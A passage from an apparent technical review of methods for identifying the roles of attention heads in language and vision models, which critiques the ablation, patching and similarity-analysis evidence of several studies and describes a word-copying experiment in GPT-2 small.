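| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | ImageNet-A | 49.9 | 25.5 | 47.3 | 10 / 4 |
| ViT-L-14, LAION | ImageNet-A | 53.8 | 42.4 | 52.9 | 21 / 3 |
| ViT-B-16, LAION | CIFAR-10 | 82.8 | 78.9 | 75.4 | 13 / 6 |

In most cases, removing the high-scoring heads did more damage, but the comparison is unfair because that group is also larger. In the last row, however, removing 6 low-scoring heads reduced accuracy more than removing 13 high-scoring ones. On CIFAR-10, removing the low-scoring heads did at least slightly more damage in three of the six models.

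A better comparison is to remove the same number of heads at random, excluding the high scorers. The researchers did this and averaged the results over five draws. It did less damage than removing the high scorers, though the gap was smaller in larger models. The paper doesn't describe matching the heads by layer. In the OpenAI ViT-B-16, six of the ten high scorers are in the last layer, so some of their importance might come from their position.

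The best evidence that the labels mean something comes from removing the heads for one concept. Removing the location heads from a ViT-B-16 reduced its accuracy at recognising a photo's country from 22.8% to 14.1%, while removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. The result for object heads is much weaker. In a ViT-B-32, removing them lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for location heads and 0.4 for colour heads.

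### Measured bias

The paper's title refers to its claim that the heads CLIP needs most are also the main source of its social bias. The researchers gave the models neutral texts, each naming one of 104 occupations, and checked which faces matched each text best. They measured bias with MaxSkew, which is higher when one group is more over-represented among the top matches.

Removing the high-scoring heads from the OpenAI ViT-B-16 lowered its racial skew on FairFace, a set of face photos, from 64.6 to 55.6, and its gender skew from 40.2 to 38.2. Many of the other reductions were much smaller, such as 41.24 to 41.11, and one value rose slightly. On a second dataset, the same model's gender skew rose from 0.81 to 2.03.

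The paper also reports no skew values after removing random or low-scoring heads, a control it includes for accuracy. A damaged model matches faces to occupations more haphazardly, which could reduce skew regardless of which heads were removed. The model with the largest drop in racial skew on FairFace also lost a great deal of accuracy. The results therefore don't show that high-scoring heads contribute more to bias than other heads.

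### Comparing a head's outputs across formats

A more direct way to test whether a head encodes a concept consistently is to vary everything else about the prompt. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, did this for seven relations between words, including antonyms, synonyms, plurals and past tenses. They presented each relation in three formats: question-and-answer examples in English, the same in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They used 50 prompts for each relation in each format, 1,050 in total, and ran them on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

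They scored heads using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they took its output at the last token of every prompt and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of outputs. They then built a second matrix with a 1 for each pair of prompts that shared a concept and a 0 for every other pair. The score is the rank correlation between the two:

Concept-RSA(h) = ρ( similarity of h's outputs, same concept or not )

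where ρ is Spearman's correlation over all pairs. The table shows two invented heads on four prompts, an antonym prompt and a plural prompt in each of two formats.

| Pair of prompts | Same concept | Head H | Head J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Plural open, plural multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Antonym open, plural open | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
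| Antonym open, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural open | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Head H scores 1 because its outputs are similar exactly when the concept is the same. Head J's outputs depend on the format, and it scores −0.5. If the second matrix marked pairs with the same format instead, the two scores would swap.

Even a perfect head can score only about 0.60 on the full set when the similarities have no ties, because only about 14% of the pairs share a concept. A head can also get a positive score without ignoring format. About a third of the same-concept pairs also share a format, so a head that grouped antonym prompts only within each format, and was otherwise random, would still score about 0.2.

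### Function-vector heads

Opiełka and colleagues compared this ranking with one based on patching. They took prompts with several worked examples and broke the relation between the words, for instance by changing "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean →" to "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean →". They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much more probable the right answer ("Dirty") became. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

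CIE(h) = P(answer | broken prompt, h set to its average) − P(answer | broken prompt)

They averaged the effect over the prompts for each combination of concept and format, then averaged those results across all combinations. Researchers call the heads with the largest average effects function-vector heads. The sum of these heads' outputs is a function vector, and adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without any examples. Opiełka and colleagues built "concept vectors" in the same way from the heads with the highest Concept-RSA.

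The table shows how many heads appeared at the top of both rankings. The last column gives how many heads two random lists of 100 would share on average.

| Model | Heads | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Chance, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 12.8 |
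| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2.0 |

The top few heads in the two rankings are largely distinct, and the researchers conclude that the two kinds of head are too. But two random rankings would also share almost nothing in lists this short. In the top 100, the overlap is about three to seven times what chance would give, so the rankings are weakly related. The patching ranking also becomes less meaningful further down, because most heads have an effect close to zero.

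### When the format changes

The two groups of heads behave very differently when the format changes. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same concept had a cosine similarity close to zero between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Within a type of format, their average similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.55 for concept vectors. The function vectors still grouped by format when the researchers changed the multiple-choice prompts to ask for the word itself instead of a letter, so the letter answers alone don't explain the difference.

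Steering the model with the vectors shows the effect. One test prompt gave three English antonyms, then two translations from English into French, and ended with "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B assigned a 49% probability to the start of the French word for "salty" and 2% to "sweet". Adding an antonym function vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from French prompts promoted the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors from all three formats raised the probability of "sweet", by 49, 54 and 35 points.

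Concept vectors from English antonym prompts also steered the model towards the Spanish antonym in prompts whose antonyms were in Spanish. The vectors therefore don't seem to represent only "English antonym", and the surrounding prompt seems to determine the language.

Concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples, and patching did not identify the heads that produce them. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads can strengthen a task already present in the prompt but can't start one.

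Three heads in the 70B model ranked in the top ten by causal effect in every format, so they are perfectly consistent by the recurrence measures used earlier. Yet their outputs for a given concept are nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. A head can therefore be important in every format without representing the task consistently across them.

Nearly orthogonal outputs may still have something in common. When the researchers patched heads' outputs from multiple-choice prompts into broken open-ended English prompts, the strongest head raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points. Patching in the other direction raised it by only 2 points. In all six combinations of formats, the five strongest heads included one to four of the original top five function-vector heads and none of the top five concept-vector heads.

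### Removing concept-vector heads

Patching may underestimate concept-vector heads because it measures whether a single head can restore a task that the prompt no longer shows. Removing heads while leaving the prompt intact tests whether the model uses them. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to continue abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, with words or symbols in place of the letters.

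A concept score was computed for each head over 1,200 items that varied in pattern, vocabulary and answer format. Heads were then removed in order of this score, in order of estimated patching effect, or at random. Removing the heads with the highest concept scores lowered accuracy more than random removal in all 17 models. At its worst point, it lowered accuracy by an average of 20.7 percentage points more than random removal did, compared with 42.6 points for function-vector heads. The randomly chosen heads were not matched by layer to the heads they were compared with, so part of both differences could be due to layer depth.

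Pinier and colleagues also scored heads against human brain activity. They used EEG recordings of people solving the same kind of pattern and measured how differently the brain responded to each pair of patterns. A head scored high if it separated the patterns similarly. This score was almost unrelated to the patching effect (average rank correlation 0.017). On average, removing the most brain-like heads lowered performance by at most 12.8 points more than removing random heads.

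The method is the same as for the concept score, but with a different reference matrix. The brain comparison uses only eight patterns, which give 28 pairs, so the score of any one head is uncertain. A high similarity score means that a head matches a particular reference. Pinier and colleagues caution that even a high concept score doesn't prove that the head ignores format or that the model uses it.

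### Heads that name the task

Some heads encode a concept in a form that can be read as words. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) multiplied each head's output by the matrix that turns the residual stream into scores for the next token. This shows which tokens the output would promote if it were the final result. With the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", one head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave "cities", "towns" and the Chinese word for "city". It also gave "cities" for the prompt "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which doesn't contain the word "city". When the task was to name the maker of a product, the same head gave "companies".

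Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies on a prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on a list of words for the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. It qualifies for a prompting style if it does this on at least 10% of that style's prompts, so the measure is an activation frequency with a low threshold.

Another problem is that many instruction prompts contain a word from the list, so a head could qualify by copying "city" from "The capital city of Japan is". Prompts that contain only examples usually don't have this problem, so heads that qualify with both prompt styles are more convincing.

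On average across 17 tasks, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were common to the two styles. The researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly, which may raise the figure. They found similar heads when three other language models wrote the lists of task words, so the result doesn't depend heavily on the researchers' choice of words.

### The 10% to 90% of task performance

To test whether these heads affect the answer, Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts for a task and patched them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, and outputs from instruction prompts and example prompts had similar effects. Patching in the same heads' outputs from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not have the same effect.

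Yang and colleagues got the 10% to 90% result by patching a group of heads at once and multiplying their outputs by a chosen factor, so it shows what the heads can do when amplified, not how much they contribute in normal use. The effect also depends on the size of the factor. In a test on programming tasks, moderately amplifying the "Python" heads made the model switch from JavaScript to Python, but amplifying them too much made it repeat the word "Python".

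The heads' natural strength also seems to matter, since their outputs tended to be larger on prompts that the model answered correctly. As the researchers added examples to the prompt, accuracy on 14 of the 17 tasks rose with the number of lexical task heads or the size of their outputs.

Given the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of the carmaker Dodge, because the missile example could illustrate either a product's maker or its country. On prompts with this kind of ambiguous example, fewer heads for the "maker" task were active than on unambiguous prompts, and the heads for the "country" task were more active. A head's frequency over a prompt set therefore depends partly on how clear the task is from the prompts.

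### Why encoding and effect seem to agree in one study and not the other

Yang and colleagues chose heads for what they encode and found that these heads affected the answer. Opiełka and colleagues also chose heads for what they encode, but patching did not identify those heads. The results are less contradictory than they look, because Opiełka and colleagues patched one head at a time without amplifying it, while Yang and colleagues patched whole groups and amplified them. A head whose effect is too weak to detect when it is patched alone could still contribute to the effect of an amplified group.

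Yang and colleagues also did not rank every head by its causal effect, so their experiment doesn't show that such a ranking would pick out the same heads. Their lexical task heads overlapped little with the top 20 function-vector heads, which agrees with what Opiełka and colleagues found.

How researchers choose heads also affects how much two prompting styles appear to share. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) looked for function-vector heads separately with examples and with instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where Yang and colleagues found 73% sharing, the two lists of 20 heads shared only 4. In two smaller Llama models, they shared 7.

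Some of this gap comes from the selection rules. A fixed top 20 excludes a head that drops from 20th place to 21st, while a 10% threshold keeps a head whose frequency falls from 90% to 15%. Davidson and colleagues also averaged effects over many tasks, whereas Yang and colleagues listed heads for each task. But the function vectors from the two styles seem to carry partly different information. Adding both usually helped the model more than adding either alone, although for some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

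Neither Yang and colleagues nor Opiełka and colleagues scored their heads with the other group's measure. Lexical task heads might score high on Concept-RSA, since they write similar words when the same task is posed in different styles. They might also score low, because the rest of a head's output can vary even when one of its top ten words matches. Computing both scores for every head in one model would show whether the two measures pick out the same heads. Removing the top heads from each list and, as a control, random heads from the same layers would show how much the model depends on them.

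## Consistent heads with small ablation effects: redundancy and the choice of ablation

A head can push the model towards the right answer on every prompt and still make little difference when a researcher removes it. Later parts of the model may then make up for some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Another head may already be doing the same job. The size of the effect also depends on the kind of ablation, because zero and mean ablation remove different parts of a head's output.

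### Direct effect and total effect

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by comparing two numbers. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, ignoring any response from later components. They calculated it from an ordinary run. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablated the head and let the rest of the model run as usual. Then

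self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text (resample ablation), which brings the head's direct effect close to zero. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5, that is a change of about −0.5. If the correct token's logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They tested individual heads in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text instead of prompts for one task. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The repair was partial on average, so ablating a head still lowered the logit noticeably. It also varied too much from token to token for a simple rule, such as "later layers restore 70%", to fit the data. On some tokens the repair was larger than the direct effect, so the model did better without the head. Some heads with sizeable direct effects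 showed no clear relationship between the direct effect and the change in the logit.

### Three ways a model can make up for a missing head

The simplest kind of repair comes from normalisation. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head with nothing else downstream

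change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

With an original logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has compensated for the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They treat this as a rough indication because they had to limit the percentage to between 0 and 100 to avoid extreme values. The estimate also depends on their choice of metric. In the example, a wrong answer's logit of 14 would rise by 0.28, almost as much as the right answer's, so most of this repair would not show up in the logit difference.

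A second kind of repair comes from later components that normally cancel part of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small behaves this way on the Mary-and-John sentences, suppressing "Mary" less when a Name Mover no longer promotes it.

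Some neurons in feed-forward layers also compensate for an ablated head, but different neurons do so on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda took the tokens with the most self-repair and listed the ten neurons that contributed most to it on each token. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists.

The third kind is backup heads, such as those that stand in for the Name Movers in GPT-2 small. To explain them, Rushing and Nanda speculate that an early component writes a signal that a name is needed, and that the first head able to supply one does so and writes a signal that this is done. Without that head, the original signal would remain and a later head would respond to it.

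If a later component mostly cancels a head's output, the head contributes little even in an ordinary run. A head with a backup, however, may supply the whole answer in an ordinary run, even though the model can do without it.

### How a steady contribution becomes an erratic effect

The table shows an invented Head K on six prompts. The drop in the last row is the direct effect minus the self-repair.

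| Head K (logits) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean | Mean ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 35 |
| Self-repair | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Drop when ablated | 0.20 | 0.07 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

Head K pushes towards the right answer by almost the same amount on all six prompts, but when scored by ablation, it helps on only four and seems to do harm on the other two.

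If the model had instead repaired exactly 80% of the direct effect on every prompt, the average drop would still be 0.10, but the mean divided by the standard deviation would have stayed at 35. So the ablation effect is small because the model repairs most of the direct effect, and erratic because the share it repairs varies across prompts. When a head scores badly on ablation effects, it's worth computing the same score on its direct effects before concluding that the head itself is irregular.

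This check works only for heads that write towards the answer directly. A head that passes information to later heads may have a direct effect near zero and still be essential. Ablating heads in early layers often does more damage than their direct effects would suggest, because later components depend on what those heads write.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a smaller problem for finding the main parts of a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even when self-repair compensates for a large share of the effect of ablating them. Heads near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified.

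### Removing heads in pairs

Self-repair needs a later component that reacts to the ablation. Two heads in the same layer can't react to each other, but they can still be redundant if both write the same thing and later layers need it only once. Ablating one head at a time would miss both. Here is how much removing two invented heads, P and Q, could lower the answer's log-probability:

| Relationship | Remove P | Remove Q | Remove both |
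|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both heads are needed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Comparing the joint effect with the sum of the two single effects distinguishes the three cases. The joint effect equals the sum in the first row, is larger in the second and is smaller in the third.

Pairs of heads in a study of sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with a user ahead of accuracy, show why this comparison is needed. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure and told it to respond as someone who was warm, ingratiating, afraid of conflict or neutral. They then ablated 96 heads in six layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

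Ablating two heads in layer 22 together disrupted the "warm" responses substantially more than ablating either one alone. Jain and colleagues interpret this as the two heads doing complementary work. But the joint effect would also be larger than either single effect if the heads' effects simply added, or if either head were enough to produce the response. For other pairs, ablating both caused little extra disruption, which they attribute to the heads compensating for each other. But if two heads were each other's only backup, ablating both would cause far more disruption than ablating one. Little extra disruption fits better with two heads that are both needed, or with a third component that replaces them.

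### Causal head gating

Testing every pair takes many runs, and testing every possible group is impossible. Causal head gating, the method of Nam and colleagues that fits a multiplier between 0 and 1 to each head's output, adjusts all the heads at once. An optimiser leaves the model's own weights unchanged and looks for the multipliers, or gates, that minimise

loss = −Σ log P(correct text) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G)

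where G is a head's gate and σ⁻¹(G) = ln(G / (1 − G)), which is large when the gate is near 1 and very negative when it is near 0. The first term rewards good predictions. The second pushes gates up if λ is positive and down if λ is negative. Nam and colleagues limit the second term so that the first one dominates.

The push is needed because a gate may stay near 1 either because the head is useful or because closing the gate made no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore first fit the gates with λ = 0, then run two more fits from that starting point, one with a push up (G⁺) and one with a push down (G⁻). A useful head's gate stays open even when pushed down, a harmful head's gate closes even when pushed up, and an irrelevant head's gate moves in whichever direction it is pushed. The table gives invented gate values for one head of each type, with the three scores that Nam and colleagues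 calculate from such values.

| Head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitation: G⁻ | Interference: 1 − G⁺ | Irrelevance: G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Interfering | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Irrelevant | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

The researchers checked the labels by opening and closing individual gates within the G⁺ set. Closing the gates of facilitating heads lowered the log-probability of the correct text, closing those of interfering heads raised it, and closing those of irrelevant heads had little effect.

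They repeated this from ten random starts for each task and model. They counted a head as facilitating or interfering if that score was at least 0.5, and 84.0% of heads did one or the other in at least one fit. But the share that facilitated in all ten fits was at most 1.5% on syntax, 3.0% to 4.5% on commonsense questions in three of the four Llama models (18.7% in the largest), and 18.3% to 38.3% on mathematics. Almost no heads interfered in all ten fits on any task.

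Redundancy would produce this pattern. If three heads are interchangeable and the push towards zero leaves only one of them open, depending on the random start, each head would facilitate in about a third of fits. Over ten fits, each would have a 98% chance of facilitating at least once and about a 1 in 59,000 chance of facilitating every time.

But random variation in the fitting would also put many heads in at least one fit and few in all ten, so the results should be compared with random selection. About 26% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 on syntax. If the 26% were chosen at random in each fit, about 95% of heads would appear in at least one fit and almost none in all ten. The actual figures were about 70% and 1%, so the fits overlap more than random selections would. For mathematics, where 53% of heads reached the threshold, random selection would put only 0.2% of heads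 in all ten fits.

A researcher could distinguish redundancy from noise by checking whether one head's gate tends to be open in the fits where another's is closed. Interchangeable heads should show this pattern because they can replace one another, whereas independent fitting errors would not produce it.

Nam and colleagues suggest that mathematics has more heads that always facilitate because it needs a larger circuit. Another possible explanation is that the model had to predict entire worked solutions, which include ordinary English and mathematical notation as well as reasoning. A head could facilitate in all ten fits by helping with any of these.

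### Agreement between fits, prompts and retrained models

Agreement between fits does not show that a head is consistent across prompts, because causal head gating fits one gate to each head for the whole dataset. If a head is essential on a tenth of the prompts and useless on the others, its gate could stay open in all ten fits. A head could also help on every prompt and still have its gate close in half the fits if it has a good substitute.

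Retraining a model from scratch raises a different question, whether a similar head would form again. The researchers behind *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* trained small models in 26 configurations, the largest with 124 million parameters. They trained 50 copies of most configurations and 5 copies of the 12-layer ones, each from a different random start. Head 3 in one copy need not correspond to head 3 in another, so they searched each layer for the best match:

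stability(h) = average over other copies of [ max over heads j in the same layer of the mean similarity between h and j ]

The similarity is the cosine between the two heads' attention patterns on the same prompt, averaged over 100 prompts. In one eight-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Across the deeper models, the least stable heads were generally in the middle layers.

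Part of this difference may come from the matching, because heads in the early and late layers also resembled their neighbours more. If all eight heads in a layer attended mainly to the first token, each would have an excellent match in every other copy, whatever else it did.

Stability was also a poor guide to importance. Within each layer, a head's stability had only a small, noisy correlation with the damage from ablating it. The correlation tended to become more negative in deeper layers, where the less stable heads mattered somewhat more. Stability also depends partly on how the model was trained. Using a different form of weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, made heads in the deeper models more stable and barely changed performance.

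Low stability across retrained copies is not evidence against a claim about one trained model. A head in GPT-2 small could copy names on every prompt even if a retrained copy would have no similar head. Low stability would matter, though, to someone who wanted to monitor the same head in the next version of a model.

### What zero and mean ablation remove

We can write a head's output on prompt x as its average over a reference set of prompts plus a deviation:

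h(x) = h̄ + d(x)

Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only d(x).

Suppose the correct answer is always "yes" and a head adds 0.58, 0.62, 0.60 and 0.60 to its logit on four prompts, an average of 0.60. If nothing else in the model responds, zero ablation lowers the logit by about 0.6 every time, so the head helps on 4/4 prompts. Mean ablation changes the logit by at most 0.02, and the head helps on 1/4. Because the head's output is almost the same on every prompt, it looks reliably important under zero ablation but irrelevant under mean ablation.

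When the correct answer is always the same token, the direct losses from mean ablation must average zero over the reference prompts, however useful the head is. This problem does not arise for a Name Mover, because the correct name changes from sentence to sentence. The head's average output favours no particular name, so mean ablation removes the part of its output that favours "Mary".

The better method depends on what the researcher wants to know. Mean ablation tests whether the model needs the information that distinguishes one prompt from another. Zero ablation also tests whether the model needs the constant part of the head's output, but a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the head normally produces. Resample ablation replaces d(x) with another prompt's deviation, which adds random variation to each measurement, so a researcher who wants a score for each prompt should average over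 several replacements.

The methods disagreed for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, which Rushing and Nanda picked as a clear illustration. Only the final normalisation comes after this head. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head's direct effect was positive, which would make a helpful head appear harmful. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation lowered the normalisation's divisor on all the tokens where that head's direct effects were strongest, mean ablation on 98.75% of them, and resample ablation on 90.66%. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or keeping the divisor fixed, although they note that zeroing doesn't always have an extreme effect.

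Zero ablation and mean ablation gave similar results for a group of heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, repeatedly zeroed random sets of heads and used regression to estimate how much each head mattered. They then ablated the five heads that mattered most for the GSM8K maths problems. Zero ablation lowered accuracy by 40.6 percentage points (standard deviation 6.8) and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3 (5.9). Zeroing five random heads lowered it by 6.0 (5.8).

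Most of what these five heads contribute to the task must therefore vary with the prompt. But the result only covers the group's overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the two methods give similar results for each head, or whether the model fails on the same problems under both.

Bair and colleagues also found heads whose removal hurt performance on almost everything. Zeroing one head in the first layer lowered accuracy by an average of 47.0 points on two programming tests and 13.2 on four general benchmarks. This head attends overwhelmingly to the special token that starts every text. Before the first layer, that token's vector is the same in every prompt, so the head's output must be nearly the same every time. If so, mean ablation should do much less damage than zeroing did.

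### When activity and effect don't match

A head can stand out under ablation but not on measures of attention. In the sycophancy study, a head in layer 30 had the highest "specificity" of any head, relative to its value for the neutral persona, but it didn't stand out on any of the attention measures. Jain and colleagues define specificity as the disruption from zero ablation divided by the disruption from mean ablation. They take a high ratio to mean that the head carries information that its average output can't replace.

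A high ratio is better evidence for the opposite, because it means that zeroing the head does a lot of damage while substituting the average does little. The head may contribute something nearly constant, which would help to explain why measures of changing attention did not detect it. Whether a contribution counts as constant depends on the reference set. An average over only the "warm" prompts would keep whatever the warm persona adds, while an average over all four personas would mix it with what the other personas add.

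Heads that look important for one kind of sycophancy may also matter little. Jain and colleagues ablated all the highest-priority heads for the warm persona together, and this disrupted less than 5% of the layer's causal effect. The model's computation must be spread over many other components.

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report a clearer case of heads that are regularly active but have little effect. They compared models before and after distillation, which here means training on a stronger model's written reasoning. They found heads that became consistently active in the circuits for competition maths problems, and zeroed 5 to 10 of them together.

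In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Zeroing heads found only in the base model's circuits raised it by the same amount. By contrast, zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the smaller model's score to zero on all four benchmarks.

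Park and colleagues consider the heads causally important for reasoning, but these results provide little support for that. The models may have enough redundancy to work without them. Or the search may have found heads that affect the style of the answer. It compared openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem" with the base model's more direct ones, and a head could help produce the first kind without helping to solve the problem. In a different model, trained on worked solutions, however, zeroing about ten such heads often brought scores close to zero.

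### Reading consistency beside effect size

A head's consistency can be high or low and its effect large or small, and each combination has several possible explanations. In the table below, consistency is how regularly the head shows a behaviour or a direct effect across prompts, and effect is the average loss after removing only that head, compared with removing random heads. All the tests assume that the code removes the head's output before the output projection mixes it with the other heads' outputs.

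A researcher who ablates a group of heads should also ablate each head alone and compare the group's effect with the sum of the individual effects. Random groups of the same size from the same layers provide the baseline.

| Consistency | Effect | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The head does something the task needs; it supports almost every prediction; zero ablation removed a constant that later layers rely on | Measure the effect on control prompts; repeat with mean ablation |
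| High | Small | Later components repair the loss; another head does the same job; the task doesn't use what the head writes; mean ablation left a constant contribution in place | Compare direct and total effects; remove the head together with its likely substitutes; repeat with zero ablation |
| Low | Large | The head matters only for some templates; a few extreme prompts dominate the average; the head contributes steadily but repair varies | Score each template separately; test new prompts like the extreme ones; score the direct effects |
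| Low | Small | The head plays no part in the task; several heads share the job and different ones act on different prompts; the head helps on some prompts and does harm on others | Remove the group of heads that may share the job; look at the size of the effects without their signs |

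## Word copying in GPT-2: a stable ranking that did not prove task-specific

When a head has a large effect on every prompt for a task, the next step is to test the effect of removing it on a different task. Huang did this in GPT-2 small with a very simple copying task.

Each copying prompt lists four words, then repeats the list and stops before the last word, as in "river green table cloud. river green table", where the correct next word is "cloud". Huang drew the words at random from a pool of common one-token English words, so the model has to look back at the first list to find the answer. This is a short version of the repeated-sequence test for induction heads. GPT-2 small chose the right word on 199 of 200 prompts.

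Huang split the 200 prompts in half before measuring any head. On the first 100, the discovery half, Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn, recorded the average drop in the log-probability of the correct word, and picked the five heads with the largest drops. Huang used the other 100, the held-out half, only to test those five, so luck in the selection could not inflate the test results.

For the control task, Huang wrote 200 addition prompts such as "Q: 7+5=", with numbers from 1 to 20, and never used them to choose heads.

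### Results on the held-out half

All 144 heads ranked in almost the same order in both halves, with a Spearman correlation of 0.974. The five chosen heads were heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1 and head 0 in layer 11, the last layer. On the held-out prompts, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474). A drop of that size cuts the word's probability by about a third.

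Huang compared this with 1,000 random groups of five heads. Their average effect was 0.029 nats, and no group reached 0.412. Each group's figure is the average effect of removing its five heads one at a time, not together. An average of 0.029 implies that the effects of all 144 heads add up to about 4.2 nats, and the five chosen heads account for about half of that.

The chosen heads might stand out only because of the layers they are in. To check, Huang built another 1,000 groups by replacing each chosen head with an unchosen one from the same layer, without using any head twice in a group. These layer-matched groups averaged 0.051 nats, and again none reached 0.412. The p-value for both comparisons comes from

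p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of control groups and k is how many of them do at least as well as the chosen heads. With k = 0 and B = 1,000, p is about 0.001, the lowest value this test can give.

If the ranking repeats, the top heads are almost guaranteed to beat random ones. There are about 481 million ways to choose five heads from 144, and very few of those groups can match the top five from one half if those five still rank near the top in the other. The size of the gap, 0.412 against 0.029, is therefore more informative than the p-value.

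### Copying minus arithmetic

Huang measures specificity as the held-out effect on copying minus the effect on arithmetic. For the chosen heads this was 0.139 nats, so their average effect on arithmetic was 0.412 − 0.139 = 0.273 nats, about two-thirds of their effect on copying. The same calculation for the random groups gives an average arithmetic effect of only about 0.018 nats. The heads that mattered most for copying were therefore also unusually important for arithmetic.

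The specificity of the random groups averaged 0.011 nats, and the middle 90% of groups ranged from −0.130 to 0.163. The chosen heads' specificity of 0.139 falls inside that range. Of the 1,000 random groups, 77 had a specificity at least that high, which gives a p-value of 0.078.

Huang then reran the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, after committing to report the result whatever it was. The chosen heads still beat both kinds of control group on copying (p = 0.001), but their specificity fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

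More prompts give a more precise estimate for each head, but they don't shrink the real differences between heads, which widen the range of the random groups. A larger prompt set therefore doesn't automatically lower this p-value, whereas it would in a t-test. The p-value of 0.274 means that many arbitrary groups have a preference for copying at least as large as that of the five heads. It doesn't show that the five heads are equally important for both tasks.

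### Why the first two results don't imply the third

The rank correlation and the comparisons on copying prompts can't show whether a head is specific to copying, because they involve no other task. Suppose one head carries the missing word forward and another supplies something that every prediction needs, and removing either worsens prediction by 0.4 nats on copying prompts. Both heads would rank near the top in each half and beat random heads by the same margin, so only their effects on the arithmetic prompts could distinguish them.

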